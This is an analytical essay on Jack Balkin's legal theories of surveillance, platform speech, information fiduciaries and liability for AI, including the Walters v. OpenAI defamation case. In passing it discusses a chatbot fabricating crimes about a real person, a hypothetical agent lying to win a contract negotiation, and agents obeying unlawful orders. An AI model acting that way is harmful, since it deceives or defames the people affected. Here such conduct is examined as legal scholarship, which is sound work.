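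Balkin began with governments, and in 2006 he and Levinson introduced the idea of the National Surveillance State. *The Constitution in the National Surveillance State* (Balkin, 2008) gave a fuller account. In such a state, officials use data to prevent problems such as terrorism, ordinary crime and benefits paid to the wrong person. Balkin expected this practice to outlast the war on terror because it had older sources: the welfare state needed to identify its claimants, and the Cold War security agencies paid for much of the early computing. He thought the only open question was what kind of surveillance state Americans would have. Authoritarian governments, he wrote, are "information gluttons and information misers", which collect all they can and disclose nothing. He argued that a democratic government should collect only what it needs, discard it at intervals and let the public see how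 officials decide.

Balkin saw three dangers. Officials focused on prevention could build a parallel system of surveillance and detention that bypasses the Bill of Rights, as he thought the Bush administration had done. Ordinary policing may then resemble that system, since a program that finds terrorists can also find people with unpaid parking tickets. And because the Constitution does not bind private companies, the government has a strong incentive to buy from them data that it could not easily collect itself. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, offered little protection because the Supreme Court had held that people have no expectation of privacy in records they give to a bank or telephone company. In 2018 the Court made an exception for records of a phone's location. Balkin wanted Congress to limit what the government may collect and buy, and to write a code of conduct for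 companies that hold personal information.

Balkin's account of the National Surveillance State drew objections. Opinio Juris' *Balkin and Levinson on the National Surveillance State* (2006) was subtitled "Why Don't I Feel Like I'm In It?", a doubt that became less convincing after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. Orin Kerr made a better objection in *The National Surveillance State*. He argued that computers were replacing human observation throughout society, so Balkin was describing a technology problem and not a new form of governance. Kerr may well be right about the label, but the incentive to buy data from companies exists under either description, and Balkin went on to develop this part of the argument.

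In 2014 he described a similar arrangement for speech. He calls it old-school speech regulation when a government threatens a speaker or publisher with fines or prison, and new-school speech regulation when it threatens, pressures or recruits the companies whose services speakers need. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) gives the example of NetzDG, a 2017 German law that required social media companies to take down hate speech and other forbidden content within 24 hours of a complaint.

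A newspaper that faces a penalty for a reporter's story has some reason to stand by the reporter. A platform that faces a penalty for a user's post has less reason to defend the user, because it has millions of users and loses almost nothing by silencing one of them. When in doubt, it deletes the post, which lawyers call collateral censorship. Balkin adds that this works much like the old licensing of printing presses, because the speaker has to wait for permission from a company employee or an algorithm. There is no judge or hearing, and often no explanation.

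*Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* (Balkin, 2018) describes free speech as a triangle of governments, the companies that own the infrastructure, and speakers. The twentieth-century model had only two sides, the state and the speaker. In Balkin's model, governments regulate speakers directly and also put pressure on the companies. The companies govern speakers through their terms of service, and speakers protest against both. These companies include social media, broadband providers, domain name registries and payment firms such as PayPal and Visa. After the white nationalist march in Charlottesville in 2017, companies of this kind, rather than the police or the courts, pushed neo-Nazi sites offline.

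Balkin would treat the companies differently according to what they do. He thinks payment firms and basic internet services should not judge content, so the law may require them to serve everyone. Search engines and social media have to rank and select, so they cannot be neutral, and he thinks the First Amendment forbids the state to dictate their choices. The state could still get them to give notice, reasons and an appeal when they remove something. Section 230, a federal statute of 1996, protects them from liability for what their users post, and Congress could make fair procedure a condition of that protection. Balkin admits that this is itself a new-school technique, though he would use it to protect speakers. The condition may also be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than he thought. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated the selection of posts for a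 feed as protected expression, so a company could argue that Congress was penalizing it for making editorial decisions.

### The information fiduciary

Fair procedure protects users when they speak, but it doesn't limit what a company learns about them while they read, search and chat. The obvious remedy is to restrict by law how companies use and share that data. The First Amendment makes this difficult because passing on information can count as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court struck down rules that protected telephone customers' records. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs. Eugene Volokh had warned that information privacy amounts to a right to stop people from speaking about you.

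Balkin first used the idea of information fiduciaries in class, to show how the law might protect digital privacy without violating the First Amendment. He described this use in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) and developed the idea into a full theory in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016).

A doctor who sells a patient's diagnosis to a newspaper is speaking truthfully, but the law may punish the sale, and hardly anyone thinks the Constitution forbids that. The patient had to disclose the facts to get treatment, could not check what the doctor did with them, and relied on the doctor's good faith. The law calls someone in the doctor's position a fiduciary, meaning a person who owes special duties of loyalty to another who is vulnerable to them. A stranger who learned of the diagnosis another way would owe the patient no such duty.

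Balkin argues that many digital companies have a relationship with their users like the one doctors and lawyers have with their patients and clients. Users depend on these companies and reveal a great deal to them, while the companies invite trust and reveal little about how they work. He calls such companies information fiduciaries. If he is right about the relationship, the law may restrict what they do with users' data for the same reason it restricts doctors and lawyers.

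For Balkin, the company therefore has duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. Confidentiality and care require it to keep the data private and secure. Loyalty forbids it to betray or manipulate its users for its own benefit. Balkin adds that the duties must "run with the data", so any business that receives the data from the company has the same obligations.

Balkin applies this to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2014 Facebook let a data scientist, Aleksandr Kogan, use its data for social science research. Kogan paid people a few dollars to take a personality quiz and had them sign in through Facebook, which gave him access to their data and that of all their Facebook friends. About 300,000 people took the quiz, which gave him access to about 87 million profiles. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that built psychological profiles to target political advertising.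 Facebook found out in 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted, but it did not make sure this was done, and it told the public nothing until journalists broke the story in 2018.

In Balkin's view, Facebook breached its duties of confidentiality and care because it failed to vet or audit the people it dealt with and failed to get the data back. It probably breached its duty of loyalty too, since it made money by sharing data with outside developers and so had a reason not to look closely at what they did with it. Under the usual approach, a company may do whatever its users have agreed to. But most of the 87 million had never seen the quiz, so whether they clicked "accept" somewhere in Facebook's settings seems irrelevant. Balkin's theory addresses the wrong directly, because it holds Facebook to the standard of a trustworthy keeper of their data.

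Balkin acknowledges that the analogy between digital companies and doctors is loose. The companies are not trained professionals, and people expect less of them. A doctor who notices signs of an illness ought to mention it, but nobody expects that of a search engine. Doctors also charge for their services, while social media companies give theirs away in return for the right to show targeted advertisements. Balkin assumes that this bargain is not in itself a betrayal. In his view, Facebook may use people's data to sell them shampoo, but not in ways they would reasonably find unexpected or abusive. At a minimum, he writes, such companies "may not act like con artists".

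That standard is weaker than it appears, because what people find unexpected depends on what companies have already accustomed them to. A firm that intrudes a little further each year may never violate it.

### Khan and Pozen's objection

David Pozen read a draft of the triangle essay, and Balkin thanks him in it. A year later, Pozen and Lina Khan, an antitrust scholar who went on to chair the Federal Trade Commission, published "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" in the *Harvard Law Review*. Pozen presented the critique on Balkin's own blog in *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019), and Khan and Pozen introduced a series of responses to the critique in *Symposium*, on the Law and Political Economy Project's site.

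In their most technical point, Khan and Pozen doubt that a company can be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, as Facebook was at the time, and directors there owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. Facebook's shareholders profit when the company gathers more data and holds people's attention for longer, so loyalty to users would often mean disloyalty to shareholders. A strict duty to users would end the advertising business, while a mild one would let the company carry on much as before and call itself a fiduciary. Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies* pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, appeared to endorse the idea in an interview, which did not help Balkin's case.

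Khan and Pozen also argue that the fiduciary model does not address market power. Facebook could treat every user loyally and still dominate its market, and duties owed to users would not help its rivals or the newspapers that have lost their advertising. Khan and Pozen feared that legislators would adopt the model and think they had done enough to regulate the platforms.

The point about Delaware is the weakest of these. Directors have to seek profit within the law, so a company that pays the minimum wage does not betray its shareholders, and neither would a company that obeyed an act of Congress requiring loyalty to users. Trust companies and investment advisers also have shareholders, yet they owe fiduciary duties to their clients. Andrew Tuch, a corporate law scholar, defends the model against this criticism in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on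 Corporate Governance, 2020).

Balkin gave his own answer in "The Fiduciary Model of Privacy", whose abstract is reprinted in *Fiduciaries* (2020). He restates the argument that users' dependence and vulnerability justify fiduciary duties, and holds that neither privacy reform nor antitrust reform is enough without the other. This seems right, because splitting Facebook into three would produce three companies that make their money by collecting data and might compete to collect more of it. The fiduciary idea has not displaced antitrust in practice either. The federal government sued both Google and Facebook for monopolisation in 2020, and Khan ran one of the two federal antitrust agencies from 2021 to 2025.

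The objection about the business model is much harder to answer. Balkin reconciles loyalty with targeted advertising only by letting users' expectations define what loyalty requires, but a doctor could not excuse a conflict of interest by showing that patients had got used to it. Daniel Solove, the former ISP fellow, replies on TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the idea "far too literally" and overlooked work on it that predates Balkin's. Solove's own proposal was to adapt concepts from fiduciary law, not to apply that law directly to websites. That is a reasonable defence, but someone still has to specify what the adapted duty forbids. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) takes up that task, focusing on companies' self-dealing at the expense of people who trust them with their data.

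### Bills and laws

Harold Feld, a lawyer who specialises in telecommunications policy, noted during the symposium on the LPE Project site that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. He thought the idea more valuable as a model for legislation.

The main federal attempt is the Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz and other Democrats introduced in December 2018. It would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services. The duty of loyalty would have barred a company from using data to benefit itself to a user's detriment, but only if the use would cause foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. Most targeted advertising would easily have been allowed, which bears out Khan and Pozen's suspicion that legislators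 would choose the mild version. Schatz reintroduced the bill in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and each time it expired without becoming law.

A 2019 New York bill, which also failed, went further. It provided that a company's duty to consumers would override any duty to its shareholders, which would have resolved the Delaware problem.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 adopts the language of fiduciaries, calling any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data a "data fiduciary". The duties it imposes, such as obtaining consent, keeping data secure and erasing it when it is no longer needed, mostly resemble those in European data protection law. The Act contains no general duty of loyalty of the kind Balkin describes. The government issued detailed rules in November 2025 and gave organisations eighteen months to comply with most of them.

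None of these measures was written with AI assistants in mind, but the Data Care Act defined an online service broadly enough to cover the companies that run them. The analogy with doctors and lawyers fits an assistant better than it fitted Facebook. People ask assistants for advice about their health, money and marriages, and many pay a subscription, which removes some of the conflict of interest that advertising creates. Balkin had already extended the fiduciary idea to operators of robots and AI agents in the first of his three laws of robotics.

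## Law for algorithms, robots and AI agents

Balkin set out his approach to robots and AI in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), a reply to *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) by Ryan Calo, a law professor who works on robotics. Calo had argued that lawyers could deal better with robots by drawing on what they had learned from the internet. Balkin called Calo's account "just terrific" but rejected its method of identifying a technology's "essential qualities" and asking how law should respond to them.

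Calo named three such qualities. Robots can injure people physically, they behave in ways that nobody predicted, and people tend to respond to them as if they were alive. Balkin thinks such lists go out of date. In 1991 an observer might have said that the internet was essentially a way to communicate anonymously and across borders. By 1999 it was clear that states could control much of the traffic and that users were less anonymous than they had thought. By 2008 the internet's most striking feature seemed to be how easily it let people organise. Balkin wants lawyers to ask which problems between people a technology makes salient, and to expect the answer to change.

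He applies this to physical injury. Bodily harm stands out to lawyers partly because of earlier choices by courts and legislators. American judges had limited liability for purely economic losses caused by digital technologies, and Congress had given online services several immunities.

In two footnotes, Balkin traces parts of this approach to his earlier articles. He cites his 2004 article on free speech when he asks what happens to human freedom once a technology makes a neglected problem prominent. He takes the term "scene of regulation" from a 2006 article he wrote with Reva Siegel, a Yale colleague. It means the assumptions about how the world works that legal rules rely on. A new technology upsets those assumptions, and people then compete to get the new situation described in law in terms that favour them.

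Balkin declined to build the subject around physical harm or to separate robots sharply from AI. That choice still looks sound, since courts are now hearing cases about chatbots, which have no bodies. But Calo also considered other kinds of harm, and his examples included high-speed trading and speech by algorithms. Balkin also relies on emergence, one of Calo's three qualities, about as heavily as Calo does.

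### Emergence and the substitution effect

Emergence is behaviour of a robot or program that its makers and users did not foresee. Balkin prefers the word to "autonomy", which raises difficult questions about what an AI system is. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote that "code is law", because software can constrain people much as a statute does. Balkin answers that "code is lawless" when a system learns for itself and does things nobody expected.

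Learning is only one cause of unpredictable behavior. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist the day after an automatic update. The car runs layers of software written by many programmers and takes in data from other cars. The injured cyclist might sue the owner, the retailer, the hardware designer or any of several software companies. If one of them had programmed the car to hit people, the case would be easy. Otherwise the cyclist would have to show negligence, which usually requires a harm that the defendant could have foreseen. All of them could foresee that some car would one day hit somebody, but perhaps none could foresee how or when this accident would happen. Balkin left this problem unresolved in 2015. Liability without fault would remove the need to show negligence, but he feared that it might stifle innovation and thought it might not suit criminal law.

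Balkin predicted that people would describe a program's output in whatever way served their interests. A company would claim a novel written by its program as its own work, but if the program libeled someone, the company would stress how unpredictable the program is.

Balkin uses the term "substitution effect" for the way people let robots and AI stand in for humans or animals, in some ways and for some purposes. People usually know that the robot is not alive, just as people who use margarine in place of butter know that it isn't butter. Substitution can be emotional, as when a soldier mourns a bomb-disposal robot, or calculated. A government may prefer robot soldiers because they have no families and don't come home in body bags, and a company may prefer robot workers because they won't join a union.

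Balkin calls robots and AI agents "special-purpose human beings". Each substitutes for a person in only one capacity, such as fighting, nursing or conversation, and may be better at it for that reason. He worries that this substitution hides the people behind the machine. Someone who confides in a home assistant is dealing with the company that runs it, even if it doesn't feel that way.

### Three laws for people

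Balkin turned these ideas into rules in an October 2016 lecture at Ohio State University, published the next year as *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined three laws built into every robot, the first of which forbids it to injure a human. In his abstract, Balkin instead addresses his laws to the people and organisations that use robots, algorithms and AI.

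He does so because of what he calls the homunculus fallacy, the belief that a little person with good or bad intentions sits inside the robot or program. He compares an algorithm to the golem, the clay servant that a rabbi brings to life in Jewish legend, and says that people who criticise an algorithm are really criticising the rabbi. Gorgoni (2020) explains in *Stay Human* that the substitution effect feeds the fallacy, because once a program does a person's job, people find it natural to blame the program and forget its operator.

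Under Balkin's first law, operators of robots, algorithms and AI agents are information fiduciaries, with duties of good faith toward their users and customers. Under the second, businesses that are not fiduciaries still have duties toward the public. Under the third, the central public duty is not to be an algorithmic nuisance, which means not using computing power to shift the harms of one's activities onto others. Balkin derives requirements of transparency, accountability and due process from all three laws. The second and third are arguably a single law, because the duty to the public has little content without the rule against nuisance.

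That rule protects people who never signed up for anything. *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* gives the example of a job applicant. Suppose an employer with ten vacancies and a thousand applicants buys a score that predicts who will do well. The score excludes many suitable people but lets through very few unsuitable ones, which the employer finds reasonable because it needs only ten people. Other employers then buy the same score, and a lender uses it to predict who will repay a loan. An applicant with a wrongly low score gets no interviews, falls behind on her bills and ends up with a bad credit record, which the next company feeds into its own model.

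Perhaps none of these companies meant to harm her, so a law against intentional discrimination may not apply. Negligence is also a poor fit, because Balkin would use it where a company relied on skewed data or a badly designed model, and here every company can show that the score suited its needs. He compares the companies to people who each throw a little pollutant into a river that everyone uses. Nuisance law can hold a factory liable for producing too much smoke even if it operates carefully. Algorithms make judgements so cheap that businesses make many more of them, and the side effects build up in the same way. Balkin wants the companies to bear those costs. He thinks the First Amendment permits this, even though the companies are handling information, because the law would regulate the discrimination and manipulation that result from their decisions.

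The comparison explains how harm can occur without anyone intending it, but it is less useful for measuring that harm. When an employer with ten vacancies wrongly rejects one suitable applicant, it usually hires another, so a single mistake may do society very little harm. The damage comes when the same people are rejected every time. It would be much harder to work out how much of the harm to an applicant is due to any one company than to measure what a factory puts into a river.

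Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar who studies secret algorithms, published a friendly response. In its abstract, reprinted by the blog barnoldlaw in *Turing and a Fourth Law of Robotics* (2017), he offers to broaden the methods for identifying algorithmic nuisance and proposes a fourth law of robotics. Under that law, as Gorgoni quotes it, a robot "must always indicate the identity of its creator, controller, or owner." Pasquale also wanted the original creator to build in limits on how far the system could change and records of what later influenced it.

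Balkin's laws need something like this, since nobody can hold the rabbi responsible without knowing who the rabbi is. Pasquale's other reason was that he doubted anyone could put a precise price on the alarm people feel when algorithms change their relations with one another, and he did not want compensation and cost-benefit analysis to become the whole of responsibility. This departs from the pollution analogy, which encourages people to think in terms of costs. But attaching a name to a robot does not determine how to divide the blame when many companies helped make it.

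### Risky agents without intentions

Balkin returned to the question of blame with Ian Ayres, another Yale law professor, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024). They point out that many rules on speech, copyright and crime apply only to someone with a particular state of mind. If an AI program has no state of mind, they argue, a company might escape those rules by replacing a person with a program.

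Ayres and Balkin point out that courts have long applied the law to people whose minds they cannot read, and to organizations such as corporations that have no single mind. Sometimes the law ascribes an intention, so that a person who knows an act is almost certain to injure someone is treated as having intended the injury, whatever he privately hoped. At other times it applies an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would do, so a careless driver is liable even if he was doing his best.

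Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. They think courts should, where necessary, presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. If the law would require a human being to have acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, courts should instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. If the law already requires more than reasonable care, courts should keep the higher standard, so a company that uses AI to do a fiduciary's work would owe its clients a fiduciary's care.

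They write that, in general, nobody should get "a reduced duty of care" by using an AI agent in place of a human one. This rule addresses the calculated substitution that Balkin described in 2015. A company could still replace its staff with software because software is cheaper, but doing so would not make the company harder to sue.

Ayres and Balkin respond to the objection that the law has good reasons for asking about states of mind. A public figure who sues for defamation, for example, must prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule protects some falsehoods so that people will not be afraid to speak. Ayres and Balkin reply that today's AI programs have no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

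Liability can chill companies, however, as Balkin's own work on collateral censorship shows. A company that faces liability for its chatbot's careless errors about senators may stop the chatbot from discussing senators. Ayres and Balkin say only that a negligence standard is flexible enough to avoid chilling useful innovation.

They do consider the people who want to hear what a chatbot produces, since the First Amendment also protects listeners. They answer that a speaker who defames someone with actual malice is liable even if the audience wanted to listen. This shows that listeners' interests do not raise protection above the usual level. But a company defending its chatbot would need only that level, and the defamation example does not show that courts may lower it when the speaker is a machine.

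Two other scholars, Procaccini and Tam, would change the constitutional test. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms*, they would uphold a law on algorithmic speech if it serves an important interest in health, safety or individual autonomy, does not aim to suppress a viewpoint, and restricts no more than current technology makes necessary. They would allow new forms of tort liability under this test. It looks like a better constitutional basis for Ayres and Balkin's plan than the argument about listeners, but courts would have to adopt it first.

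The authors also apply their approach to copyright. A program cannot infringe "willfully", which matters because damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 a work. Comparing one new work with one old one also makes little sense when a model can produce endless combinations of its training material. The authors would let an AI company claim fair use, the main defence to infringement, only if it had taken reasonable steps to reduce copying. These might include filters on users' inputs and the model's outputs, and a system for removing works when their owners ask.

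### The chatbot that invents crimes

Ayres and Balkin's main example is a user who asks a chatbot to list all the crimes a certain man has committed. The chatbot produces a list of crimes that never happened, with dates. Ayres and Balkin compare the chatbot to a defectively designed product. They argue that it makes no sense to ask whether it acted with malice, and that it shouldn't be compared to a careless journalist, because a journalist is supposed to investigate before publishing, while a language model predicts text.

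Several companies may have helped make the product, and each owes a duty that depends on its part. The company that trained the underlying model should have chosen the training material with reasonable care and tested for this kind of error. A company that adapted the model with further training (fine-tuning) has the same duty for the material it added. The company that offers the chatbot to the public must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use, presumably with filtering, updates when new problems appear, and warnings, though a warning does not excuse a bad design. The companies must also plan for foreseeable misuse, since any reasonable designer knows that some people will use a chatbot to defame others.

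The user is a human with intentions, so ordinary defamation law applies if he publishes the list. If he wrote the prompt to get damaging material, true or false, about a public figure, the authors would treat that as actual malice. Otherwise, he must take reasonable steps to check the list before passing it on. The authors expect that some future models will make so few errors that users may reasonably trust them, but thought such trust was unjustified in 2024.

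A similar case was already before a court in Georgia. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, and the summary falsely included an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled from the group. Walters sued OpenAI, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) described his lawsuit as apparently the first of its kind. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

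She gave three independent reasons (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated warnings and established within ninety minutes that the accusation was false. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he had conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

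Walters would probably have lost under Ayres and Balkin's approach too. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and argued that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released a product it knew would make errors. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability. Ayres and Balkin also ask for reasonable precautions rather than perfection, so they could accept that part of the ruling.

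Ayres and Balkin would disagree with Cason on two other points. She treated Walters as a public figure and asked whether OpenAI had acted with actual malice, whereas they would ask whether it had designed its system reasonably. She also gave warnings much more weight than they would. Goldman notes that if a warning is enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind have no future. He adds that OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it, which is a problem for a test based on reasonable care.

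The defence based on warnings may weaken with time. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, observes that people will increasingly believe chatbots despite the disclaimers as the technology becomes more accurate and familiar. Ayres and Balkin make a similar point about future users. When users can reasonably trust a chatbot, they are harder to blame for repeating its errors, and more of the responsibility should fall on the companies.

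Ayres and Balkin's approach solves much of the foreseeability problem that Balkin left open in 2015. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that ChatGPT would accuse Mark Walters of embezzlement, but the company knew that it sometimes invented facts about real people. If liability depends on whether the company took reasonable steps against that kind of error, nobody needs to have foreseen the particular victim. The approach works less well for emergence in its purest form, when a system does something of a kind that nobody had thought of. Ayres and Balkin would presume that programs intend only the "reasonable and foreseeable" consequences of their actions, so the foreseeability problem remains in those cases.

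### Agents that plan and act

Ayres and Balkin limit their claim about intentions to the AI programs "we currently have", and their main example is a chatbot that answers a question. AI agents now carry out long tasks on a computer and choose many of the steps themselves. Two groups of scholars think these agents call for a different approach.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that the law should impose duties on AI agents themselves. An AI agent would be a "legal actor", which can bear duties whether or not it is also a legal person with rights. In high-stakes settings, its makers would have to design it to refuse illegal orders. Responding to Balkin's remark about the rabbi and the golem, they agree that we should blame the stabber and not the knife for a stabbing. But if a knife could perceive that its owner was about to commit murder and retract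 its own blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

Balkin could call this the homunculus fallacy in a new form. An agent without money cannot pay damages, and the duty that matters in practice is the human one to build a law-abiding agent. But the disagreement is narrower than it appears, because O'Keefe and colleagues accept that human duty and approvingly quote Ayres and Balkin's rule against a reduced duty of care.

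They do, however, identify a weakness in Balkin's approach. He relies largely on liability for harm, but legal immunities often protect governments and their officials from it. Balkin noted in 2015 that robot soldiers would make it easier to win public support for a war. O'Keefe and colleagues add that AI agents may obey unlawful orders that human officials would refuse. A lawsuit several years later is a poor substitute for an official's refusal, so the case for designing AI agents to refuse unlawful orders is strongest in government.

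Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), object to the claim about intentions. They cite Ayres and Balkin's essay as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI systems cannot have intentions because they lack minds. They argue that legal intent has never described anyone's inner life, since courts infer it from conduct and corporations can be guilty of crimes that require it. They propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, while leaving responsibility with human beings.

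To support this, they ran an experiment in which they asked an AI agent to build a working web server with user authentication, then sabotaged its work with missing components, blocked permissions and corrupted files. In fifty trials the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It almost never repeated a failed command unchanged, and it succeeded most often when every kind of failure occurred at once, apparently because it then had to abandon its original plan. Courts often treat such persistence in a person as evidence of purpose.

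The experiment shows that an agent can pursue an assigned goal by means nobody chose for it, but not that an agent intends harm, since the experimenters gave it a harmless goal. The label "metaphysical denial" is rather unfair to Ayres and Balkin, who say that courts should sometimes ascribe intentions to programs. Balkin had suggested the same in 2015, as a legal fiction that would help courts hold owners and designers liable.

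But Gervais and Nay are right that the choice matters. Suppose a company tells an agent to negotiate a contract, and the agent wins it by lying to the other side. If the company is liable only for failing to take reasonable care, it may owe nothing as long as its testing and monitoring were good. If the law treats the lie as intentional and attributes it to the company, the company may be liable for fraud and may have to pay punitive damages. Ayres and Balkin allow for both approaches but say little about how a court should choose between them. Both of their worked examples are civil, but the choice is even more delicate in criminal law, where their plan could let a prosecutor win a conviction by proving carelessness when the law would ordinarily require purpose.

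The main reason for holding AI to objective standards still applies to today's agents, because the ability to plan does not by itself give a program a liberty that the law must protect. The comparison with a defective product fits agents less well, since an agent that works for days on its own is more like an employee. Employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit on the job, even if they supervised them well, and Ayres and Balkin already treat this rule as one basis for liability.

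The rule is harder to apply when an ordinary consumer gives the instructions. If someone's shopping agent cheats a seller, its owner looks like the employer, but only the company that built the agent could have trained it to be honest. Ayres and Balkin give courts reasons to hold either one liable, but no rule for dividing the damages between them.
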